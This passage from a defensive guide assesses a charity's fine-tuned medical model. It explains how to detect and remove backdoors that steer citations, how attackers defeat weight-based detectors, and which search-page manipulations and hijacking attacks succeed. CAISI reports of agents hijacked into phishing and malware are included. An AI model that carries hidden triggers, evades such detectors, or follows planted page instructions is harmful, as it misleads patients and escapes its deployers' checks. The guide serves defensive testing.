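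But refusal may be unusually fragile. Modifiers can remove much of it by subtracting a single direction from a model's activations. Judging a source may survive a change that eliminates refusals, because it draws on many abilities, including knowledge of organisations, reading comprehension and assessing whether each claim is plausible. In Pandey and colleagues' experiments, harmless training left scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, within one point of the original. On 17 requests for manipulative or misleading content, the legal model complied more often than the original under one attack, less often under another and equally often under the third.

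The direction of change is also hard to predict. Losing refusals makes a model more compliant, but its source preferences can strengthen, weaken or reverse. DeepSeek's version of Llama was less influenced by news outlets' names than Meta's was, while the adapter that Schuster and colleagues trained to ignore repetition may have strengthened a preference for government sources. A drop in refusals is therefore a good reason to retest how a model uses sources, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

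### Memory, users and documents

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to the charity's problem. The researchers tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. They first asked each question alone to find out what the model would answer from memory. Then they added a claim that a certain answer was correct and attributed it to the user, to a document or to both. Some claims were right and some were wrong.

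Each source's influence was measured by how much a correct claim from it multiplied the odds of a right answer. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

Post-training shifted the models toward favouring documents over users. The average ratio for the Llama models fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so they went from favouring users to favouring documents. For the Qwen3 models, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. That reliance would usually suit a system that answers from documents, but it could hurt the woman who takes warfarin. If she mentions that her pharmacist warned her about turmeric and the search returns a seller's page, the model may give the page more weight than her account.

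The preference was strongest when the claims were short and formulaic. With longer claims that fitted the question, the ratio came close to 1, which suggests that well-written text, such as a persuasive sales page, can matter more than its supposed source.

Most of the models accepted outside claims too easily. On average, they kept a correct answer only 31% of the time when a document contradicted it and 41% of the time when a user did. They were much better at accepting corrections, doing so about 90% of the time for documents and 87% for users.

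Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models in two ways. The ordinary training used questions with no outside claims. The mixed training used every combination of right and wrong claims from users and documents.

| Model and training | Right answers with no claims | Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | Accepted a correct claim when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 54.1% | 25% | 86% |
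| After ordinary training | 64.0% | 38% | 79% |
| After mixed training | 63.5% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 66.1% | 18% | 92% |
| After ordinary training | 76.1% | 31% | 88% |
| After mixed training | 74.6% | 67% | 65% |

Fine-tuning on harmless examples made both models harder to mislead, even when the examples had nothing to do with sources. This is probably because the models had learned the subject better and could answer more questions correctly. If so, the charity would get less of this benefit from training on its past replies, which teach a plain tone but perhaps few new medical facts.

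Mixed training also made Qwen3-8B reject more of the correct claims that would have fixed its mistakes, 35% compared with 8% before. The charity's model could therefore ignore a hospital page that corrects its outdated information about a drug. Whether the training helps overall depends on how often the search returns bad pages. With correct claims, Qwen's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, and with wrong claims it rose from 10.7% to 51.7%. Setting aside questions on which the sources disagree, the training raises Qwen's overall accuracy once more than about 15% of the claims are wrong. For Llama, the threshold is about 22%. A charity that searches only trusted medical sites might do better without this training, while one that searches the open web could benefit.

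A model's score on a general benchmark can barely change even when its response to outside claims changes greatly. After mixed training, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers more than three times as often, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by less than one point.

Li and colleagues also found that telling Qwen3-8B to answer only from the document made it rely on the document more and resist wrong claims less. Many systems with retrieval give the model this instruction.

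The experiment was limited to English multiple-choice questions and artificial claims, and its documents had no named publisher. It measures how far a model trusts a document in general, but does not measure which of two documents the model would cite. To find that out, the charity has to use the source preference score and the citation test on its own model.

### A paired test on 400 questions

Suppose the charity runs its 400-question citation test on both the original and the modified model, and a reviewer who does not know which model wrote each answer records whether it cites a misleading source. The original model does so in 20 answers (5%) and the modified model in 44 (11%).

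The two models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. A question whose fetched pages are mostly poor is likely to trip up both. Kübler and colleagues recommend comparing the models question by question with a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The results fall into four groups:

| | Modified model cites a misleading source | Modified model does not |
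|---|---|---|
| **Original model cites a misleading source** | 10 | 10 |
| **Original model does not** | 34 | 346 |

On 356 questions, the models did equally well or equally badly, and these carry no information about which is worse. The other 44 do. On 34 of them the modified model did worse, and on 10 it did better. If the modification had made no real difference, each of the 44 would have been as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 22 to 22. McNemar's statistic measures the distance from an even split:

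(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 24² / 44 = 576 / 44 ≈ 13.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about once in 20 tests and a value above 10.83 about once in 1,000, so 13.1 is strong evidence of a real change. For small numbers, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better, as Kübler and colleagues do. The chance of 34 or more heads in 44 tosses is about 1 in 5,000.

The modified model cited misleading sources in 24 more answers out of 400 than the original, an increase of 6 percentage points. The margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the true increase on questions like these is probably between 3 and 9 points. At 1,000 questions a month, the assistant would refer 30 to 90 more people to a misleading page.

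The charity can't tell from this result whether the change came from deliberate steering, an accident of training or a difference in how it set up the two models, such as the chat template. It should read the 34 answers that became worse. If 25 of them cite the same supplement shop, it should suspect the training data or the person who made the model. If they cite 30 unrelated sites, the model has more likely become worse at choosing sources in general.

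Some of the 44 differences may also be noise. Kübler and colleagues explain that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the computer processes several requests together, even with all random settings off. They cite work in which these effects made the accuracy of reasoning models vary by up to 9%. The charity can check for noise by running the original model twice. If 12 answers change, six in each direction, noise is common but balanced, so it does not explain a split of 34 to 10.

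The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If 30 of them ask about turmeric in slightly different words, one fault in the model could account for most of the 34, and the evidence would be much weaker than 1 in 5,000. It would be wise to count each group of similar questions once.

A result that falls short of significance does not show that the modification did no harm either. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, the probability that four changed answers would all be for the worse is 1 in 16, so no pattern in so few changes can pass the usual threshold of 1 in 20. *Accidental Vulnerability* reports four additional successful attacks, and even if no request had become harder to attack, that single result could have been chance. The charity needs enough questions on blood thinners for at least five answers to change, and preferably many more.

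Testing each subject separately makes false alarms more likely. If the charity tests ten subjects at the 1-in-20 threshold, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. A threshold of 1 in 200 for each subject reduces that chance to about 5%. If a subject crosses only the 1-in-20 threshold, the charity can test it again with new questions.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions on which the models are unlikely to differ. That makes sense for detecting a general decline, but it is riskier when testing for steering toward misleading sources, because a planted backdoor could affect questions that the model has always handled well.

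### What to compare, and what to do after a failure

The charity should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose that fine-tuning, merging and compression each make 14 answers worse and 6 better. The statistic for each step is 64 / 20 = 3.2, just below the threshold, so all three changes would pass. Together, they would have added 24 misleading citations, which only the comparison with the original would show.

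If a version fails, the easiest remedy is to return to the previous one. The charity trained its changes as an adapter, so it can remove the adapter, correct the examples and train again. In their second study, ElZemity and colleagues added explicit safety precautions and ethical considerations to the training examples, and the models kept or improved their safety while remaining useful. The charity could similarly include replies that explain why a shop's page is a weak source for a claim about its own product. This may help, though the study did not test citations.

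Repairing a model after training is less certain. Han and Takahashi's safety adapter worked well on average for Llama, but had sharper trade-offs with over-refusal and general ability for Qwen. It also targets harmful requests, not steering toward misleading sources. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for finding and repairing such losses, but leaves open whether repairs last through further fine-tuning and whether they work on a third party's model when nobody has the training logs. The charity is in that position with its medical model.

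After any repair, the charity needs to test the model on questions it did not use to find the fault. If it keeps adjusting the training until the model does well on the same 400 questions, it may fix little beyond those answers. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of their test prompts to build their adapter and kept the other 40% to test it. The charity could split its questions the same way, as long as both parts cover the same subjects.

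## Looking for hidden steering

The citation test can reveal a preference only on the questions the charity asks, and an attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that those questions never contain. The charity can reduce this risk by choosing its questions more carefully. It can also inspect the model for traces of a trigger, using methods from three 2026 research papers. Those papers covered backdoors that made a model agree with false statements, request commands or print malicious labels, so their results apply to source steering only by analogy.

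### Why random questions miss a rare trigger

Suppose a backdoor responds to a topic that comes up in 1 of every 10,000 questions. If q is the share of questions that contain the trigger, the probability that n randomly chosen questions all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 3,000 questions, that gives:

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

A deployer who asked 3,000 random questions would therefore have about a three-in-four chance of never activating the backdoor. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 questions, and on average only three of the answers would show the planted behaviour, few enough for their odd citations to look like ordinary mistakes.

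A rare trigger also does less harm. At 1,000 questions a month, the charity's assistant would get a question on such a topic about once in ten months, though a service with a million questions a month would get about 100 a month. Someone who wants to sell turmeric capsules also has little reason to choose a trigger that hardly anyone mentions. The most harmful triggers are therefore likely to be subjects that many people ask about, and the charity can list those.

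### Choosing questions by topic, name, language and date

Suppose the trigger is a question that mentions turmeric and warfarin together. About 1 in 200 of the charity's questions concern blood thinners, and 1 in 50 of those mention this pair, so the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens when the charity draws questions at random from narrower and narrower groups.

| Questions asked | Share that contain the trigger | Chance that none does |
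|---|---|---|
| 3,000 on any subject | 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 on any subject | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 200 about blood thinners | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| 20 that name warfarin and one of five supplements | 1 in 5 | 1% |

Twenty well-chosen questions are better at finding hidden steering than 30,000 random ones, if the charity has guessed the right subject. A backdoor that responds to "warfarin" may ignore "blood thinner", so the charity should go through its past questions and list the drugs, brand names, common misspellings, shops and health organisations that people mention.

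A backdoor could also work in only one language. If the turmeric trigger works only in Polish, English questions will never find it. Dividing the 20 questions evenly between English and Polish halves the share that contain the trigger and raises the chance of missing it from 1% to 12%. The charity would need about 40 questions to bring that chance back to about 1%.

A model has no clock, but many systems put the current date in the standing instructions, so an attacker could make the steering begin after a certain day. This is easy to overlook, but the charity can test for it by changing the date in the instructions and asking the same questions again.

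Testing every combination of 30 topics, 10 names, 4 languages and 3 dates would take 3,600 questions. If the trigger depends on at most two of these features, 300 questions are enough. The charity can pair every topic with every name, and rotate the languages and dates so that every other pair occurs too.

One question per pair is enough only if the backdoor activates every time. If it activates half the time, asking four differently worded questions instead of one cuts the chance of missing it from 50% to about 6%. The charity should use its extra questions on the riskiest subjects and, as in the citation test, compare the medical model with its base model.

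An arbitrary trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" would not appear on any list of topics, and the public would not type it. But the assistant also reads web pages, so a seller could put the phrase on its own page, and the assistant would read it whenever a search returned that page. The charity would have to examine the model itself to find such a phrase.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

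In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a question began with the trigger phrase, they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model, five clean fine-tunes of that base and one more clean fine-tune to serve as a reference. It has five steps:

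1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers. The result, ΔW, shows how the two differ.
2. Run the trusted base model on every token in its vocabulary, meaning every word or piece of a word that it can read, and record the list of numbers x that reaches each of those layers.
3. Multiply ΔW by x and measure the length of the result, s. A large s means that the layer now reacts to that token very differently.
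4. Calculate z = (s − m) / d, where m and d are the average and standard deviation of s for the same token when the clean fine-tunes are compared with one another.
5. Take each token's highest z across the layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and report the token that comes first.

The fourth step matters most. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78), so a large s mostly reflects the base model. Khilar tested three cases with and without the fourth step, and the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it.

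For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally" with honest answers, so noticing an unusual opening would not have been enough to find the trigger. Khilar then committed to a written procedure and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models with different designs, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14.

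An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. In one attack, Khilar left the first 13 layers untrained and filled them with random noise the same size as a normal fine-tune's changes. The method failed on all eight models, and the backdoor still worked perfectly in each. In another, the attacker added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed at every penalty strength, while the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

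The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every penalised model. Listing the top candidate from each layer would therefore have exposed it, but Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

A more basic problem for the charity is that its model has 8 billion parameters, while none of the models in the main results had more than 0.5 billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

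A medical model is also harder to judge than one trained on capital cities. Honest training on drug interactions should change how a model responds to "warfarin", so finding that word at the top of the list would be weak evidence of steering. The charity could train its clean models on similar medical texts to see which changes are normal, but it would then have six medical models of its own and could use one of those instead.

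Simpler weight comparisons also have trouble separating harmful training from harmless training. Tanveer measured how far the most altered row of weights stood out in three modified versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and his rule flagged all three. The score was 20.4 for a directly edited model, 14.6 for one trained on poisoned examples and 14.1 for a harmless fine-tune.

Training settings can cause false alarms too. When Khilar used the z scores to test only whether a model had a backdoor, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had learned more slowly than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the size of each model's changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. The charity does not know the uploader's settings, so it would need the rescaled version.

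### Scanning without a reference model

Sometimes a deployer has no trustworthy base model to compare with the suspect file. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can work from that file alone, although it has to run the model.

The scanner first tries rare and special tokens, alone and inside longer text, to see whether any produce strange output. It also measures the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and looks for tokens that disturb them. It then places the candidate tokens in typical chats and instructions and searches the replies for requests to start a program or to download or open a file. It does not carry out these requests. The scanner labels the model file "backdoored" if it finds a clear request of this kind, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

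Tanveer reports the verdicts on 22 files:

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored files | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scans took 6.6 to 145.6 seconds, and the useful ones produced evidence that a person could check. For example, in an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that made the model request the Notepad program.

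The verdict "suspicious" is almost worthless as a warning, because every clean file received it. The verdict "backdoored" looks much better, with no false alarms, but 17 clean files are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of seeing none in 17 files would be (1 − f)¹⁷. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

The results are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To see what that would mean, suppose a deployer scans 10,000 downloaded models and 1% of them have backdoors:

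| | Verdict "backdoored" | Verdict "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 clean models | about 1,600 | about 8,300 |

Of the roughly 1,680 models flagged as backdoored, 80 would have a backdoor, or about 5%. This is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about 45% of flagged models would have one. But showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean files with no false alarms.

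The detection rate is just as uncertain. Detecting four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and some of the five were variants of the same altered model. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on files from this set, which makes the results look better than they would on new files. The scanner gave the weaker verdict to a version packaged for Ollama, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. He does not establish that the packaging was the cause, but a charity that scans its model should scan it in the software it will use.

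The scanner would probably never give source steering its strongest verdict, because a link to a supplement shop is not a request to run a program. When Tanveer planted a fixed piece of text in GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, the scanner rated the file only "suspicious", even though the backdoor worked. A steered medical model would therefore look the same as an honest one. The scanner also focuses on rare and special tokens, but a commercial attacker would more likely choose words that patients use.

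Someone could adapt the last stage to search for shop names and web addresses instead of commands. A model that kept naming one seller after unrelated tokens would warrant further inspection. Nobody has measured how well this works, and medical models without hidden steering may also name a few websites repeatedly.

Some backdoored models output the planted text even without the trigger. Tanveer generated 39 outputs with varied settings from a model trained on poisoned examples and recovered the target phrase 31 times. He never recovered the trigger, and the same procedure found nothing in a directly edited model. Khilar cites a larger test of this approach that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The approach could be better at detecting a planted web address, which is also a fixed piece of text, than a general bias toward one publisher.

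### Feeding the model's answers back to it

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) looked for backdoors in a model only by sending it text and reading its replies. They began with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sent each reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times, stopping if they recognised a malicious output. The model had no memory of earlier steps.

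The idea is that a fine-tuned model tends to drift toward the material it was trained on most recently. One chain with a backdoored version of IBM's Granite-4.0 began with "Can you help me?". By the third step, the model's output was a question about what kind of data the user had, and at the sixth it produced the planted output. The clean version stayed on the original subject for all ten steps.

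Researchers tested six open-weight models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts on each. Feeding the models' outputs back into them exposed the backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%). Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed it in only one (0.8%), because repeating an ordinary prompt does not add the missing trigger.

Most chains failed, but at least one exposed the backdoor in every model except Gemma-3, five of the six tested. If each chain has probability p of success and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, only one of the 20 starting prompts succeeded. If 5% is the true rate for such a model, another set of 20 prompts would have about a 36% chance of finding nothing.

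The Llama result is weaker than it first appears. The clean model set off two false alarms, one when it listed surveillance cameras as a use of AI and one when it invented a science-fiction story. The backdoored model set off only one alarm, so a person who did not know which was which would have suspected the wrong one.

In this experiment, stopping the chains after four steps still exposed five models, avoided both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. However, the four-step limit comes from these same results, and Granite's backdoor first appeared at exactly the fourth step, so a deployer should allow a few more steps.

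Hasan and Hossain's backdoors were unusually easy to recognise. Of their 2,000 training examples, 1,600 (80%) were malicious, and they taught the models to print explicit labels such as "Data Exfiltration". In the drug experiment by Dong and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the examples was enough. A medical model with so little poisoned data would probably drift toward ordinary medical conversation. If it mentioned the favoured seller, the sentence might look normal.

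The amount of training data did not fully determine which categories appeared, though. Data breaches made up only 1.2% of the malicious examples but 3 of the 23 detections. Five other categories with similar numbers of examples never appeared.

This method is practical for the charity to try. The charity could turn off web search, run 20 chains of four steps on both the medical model and its base, and list every organisation, product and web address that each model mentions. That requires only 80 answers from each model. If a shop appears only in the medical model's answers, the charity could name it in its targeted questions.

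### Removing a backdoor

If the charity suspects a backdoor but cannot identify the trigger, it might try to repair the model. Das and colleagues tested two repair methods on the Llama-2 models they had made hostile or warm toward certain topics.

CROW fine-tunes a suspect model to make its activations change more consistently from one layer to the next. The method is based on the observation that these changes are fairly smooth on ordinary inputs and fluctuate more when a trigger is present. It can be used without knowing the trigger.

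CleanGen compares the unmodified suspect model with a second model that the deployer trusts. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces the word with the trusted model's choice. In a system that cites pages by number, this might catch a planted preference when the suspect model chooses the seller's page, but Das and colleagues measured tone, not citations.

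Both methods moved the models' attitudes back toward normal, but CleanGen worked better. CROW left much of the hostility planted by virtual prompt injection, the most effective of the attacks tested. CROW also tended to work less well against that backdoor when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data.

Repair with CROW overcorrected some models with planted warmth, leaving them more negative than the original model. CROW may not be the only cause, because preference training had already made some of these models more negative than the original.

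Das and colleagues conclude that these defences either make the model substantially less useful or require a lot of computation. CleanGen also needs the trusted model to be available whenever the assistant answers. If the charity has a trusted model that can correct the suspect model's medical answers, it may not need the suspect model.

Fine-tuning on clean examples, which the charity already plans to do with its own replies, may not remove a backdoor. Khilar gave 17 backdoored models one pass through clean training data, and the backdoors still worked 99% of the time.

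Editing the weights around the recovered trigger word worked better. It lowered the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 14% and passed all of Khilar's checks in 14 of the 17 models. Deleting the recovered word from the prompt was about as effective. In six direct comparisons, the backdoor's success rate fell to 5% with deletion and 10% with the weight edit, and deletion did not lower accuracy. The charity could delete a meaningless phrase from a seller's page, but not a word that the question depends on, such as "warfarin" in a question about that drug.

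### Accept, retrain or reject

A clean result from these inspections should reassure the charity only a little. If 1% of medical fine-tunes have planted steering and the targeted questions would catch 80% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance that the charity's model is steered from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500. But the chance barely falls if the charity has overlooked the kind of trigger an attacker would use.

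Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspecting a model's weights. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. These proofs do not cover backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples, and one researcher has argued that inspectors can always reconstruct these backdoors from the weights. But someone who downloads a model cannot tell which method an attacker used.

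The charity therefore needs to base its decision partly on where the model came from. It should treat any scanner warning as a lead, try the suspected trigger on both the medical model and the base, and repeat the test with new questions. If it can reproduce the problem only in the medical model, that counts against the model. A warning it can't reproduce proves nothing, because scanners often flag clean files.

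| What the charity knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| It can verify the base and every later change, the targeted questions show no unexplained shift toward a source, and no warning remains unresolved | Accept this exact version |
| It can verify the base, but the fine-tune has an unknown maker, an unexplained shift or a reproducible trigger | Discard the fine-tune and retrain from the base |
| It cannot verify the base, or the base itself has a planted trigger | Reject the model and choose another base |

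The charity's medical model falls in the middle row even if every inspection finds nothing, because its maker is unknown. The charity should spend its limited time retraining the signed base instead of running more scanners. Scanners make more sense for a hosting site that screens thousands of uploads, or for an organisation whose model is too large to retrain.

When it retrains, the charity should not reuse the uploader's training examples or adapter, since either could bring the steering back. It should then ask the new model the same targeted questions. If the new model answers medical questions less accurately than the discarded one, the charity can restrict the assistant to subjects the new model handles well and refer other questions to a pharmacist.

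## Protecting the model from manipulated pages and search results

Even if the charity retrains the signed base model and the new weights aren't biased toward anyone, the supplement seller can still steer the model's answers by publishing pages for it to read. Some of the studies of this kind of manipulation measured which products models recommend and which websites they cite, so the evidence is closer to source steering than most of the evidence on planted behaviour. But these studies tested models as the developers released them, so applying the results to a modified model takes some inference.

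A manipulated page can persuade the model with false evidence, such as an invented clinical review that describes turmeric capsules as safe to take with warfarin. A group of pages can repeat one claim so that it fills most of the five search results the charity's system opens. A page can also carry hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background telling the model to recommend the seller. Each attack needs a different defence, because a filter that looks for commands, for example, will let through a false review that contains none.

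### How often models endorse a planted product

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 44 questions they wrote about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they chose a product or service for an imaginary attacker to promote. The models searched stored Google results, and each model answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks. Each attack replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages the researchers had made, and succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

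| Attack | What the attacker publishes | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Commands to the model in text that readers cannot see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claims | False evidence in the same invisible text | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading summary | A claim in the search result's summary that the page itself lacks | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page from an institution that looks official | 14.2% | 27.3% |
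| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Ordinary-looking evidence often worked, unlike hidden commands, which almost always failed. On Google's Gemini-3-Flash, invisible text succeeded 2.3% of the time when it contained commands and 18.2% when it contained false claims. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers having trained models to recognise and refuse commands, which false evidence does not contain.

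The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack or the subject of the question.

| Model | All attacks | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
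| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues do not compare open-weight with hosted models, but their figures show no clear gap between them. Kimi-K2.6 and the two DeepSeek models, all open-weight, average about 12%. The eight hosted models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI average about 13% and include both the best and the worst performers.

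The model's size is a bigger worry for the charity. In every family with a larger and a smaller version, the smaller one did worse: Claude Haiku did worse than Sonnet, GPT nano than mini, and DeepSeek Flash than Pro. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the charity's model. Nobody ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter medical fine-tune, but expecting one to beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score of 20.1% would be optimistic.

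These rates assume that the attacker has already reached the top of the search results, which takes effort and often fails, so they overstate the everyday risk. Each attack was tested on 44 questions, so a single answer changes a rate by 2.3 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack pages and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. A Claude model gave the same judgement on every answer in a sample, and the pattern held when Claude rewrote the pages.

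Counting recommendations misses some of the harm. Among citation-chain attacks that failed, 15% still moved the answer toward the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an answer might drop the warning about bleeding without naming the seller's capsules.

### More sources or more copies

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages in tests on Gemini-3-Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two distinct pages that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single official-looking page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did changing the pages' position in the list.

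This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues' finding on repeated claims, but their models compared only two tables, while here a large hosted model read ten results, one of which was a copy. The charity's model is closer in size to the ones that repetition swayed, and its system opens only five pages. The charity should therefore guard against both copied pages and coordinated pages that are worded differently.

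### US government tests of hijacking

Hidden instructions had little effect in that experiment, but they can have much more when an attacker refines them and the model can take actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, calls this "agent hijacking" and tests models for it. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

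GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers placed attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read. They tried 31 publicly available attacks, picked the most effective for each model and task, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used software that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones.

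The comparison with closed models reflects differences in safeguards as well as weights. CAISI downloaded the open models and ran them without extra filters, as a self-hosting organisation would, but tested the US models with their providers' protections switched on. The gap therefore shows how much protection a deployer gives up by using an open model without adding safeguards. It may be wider for the charity, since fine-tuning can weaken any resistance the base model had.

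Attackers can also hijack hosted models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. An attack that succeeds against a well-defended commercial model may therefore work on the charity's model with no extra effort.

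All these tests measured harmful actions, not citations. The charity's assistant doesn't send emails, so hijacking it would do less damage, but an instruction to cite a certain page could reach it the same way.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected flooding concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit covered ten chatbots and 15 false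 claims, according to a copy in the AI Incident Database. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* adds that all ten chatbots repeated some of the claims and seven cited Pravda articles directly.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Misinformation Review, October 2025) disputes both the figure and the explanation. Its researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four did both.

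NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread. The later study used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five written to match obscure Pravda stories, and three about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The easier prompts lowered the later study's average but cannot account for the whole gap. Even if all 21 supporting answers came from the five NewsGuard prompts, they would be only 13% of the 160 answers to those prompts.

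The two studies also counted answers differently. The later study counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim, and its researchers object that NewsGuard also counted claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 of 570 answers stated a false claim outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, a combined rate of about 32%. Without the answers that carried disclaimers, the rate would have been 27%. If NewsGuard scored the Pravda audit the same way, caveats explain only a small part of the difference between the two studies' results. The rest could come from the choice of chatbots, changes to them between the tests or the wording of NewsGuard's prompts. The critics complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules.

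NewsGuard describes the cause as a deliberate campaign to get falsehoods into chatbots' answers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The later study attributes the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable publishers have written little or nothing, so a search returns whatever exists. Of the 34 Pravda citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts matched to obscure stories, and none from those about widely debunked claims.

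That pattern is good evidence that gaps matter but weaker evidence against manipulation, because someone who floods the web would expect to succeed mainly where nobody else has written. The researchers also acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The documents include a plan for such a flood, with about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. They establish intent but not whether the plan worked.

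Later audits have not settled on one rate.

| Audit | Models | Subject | Answers that repeated or supported false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims from Pravda | 33% |
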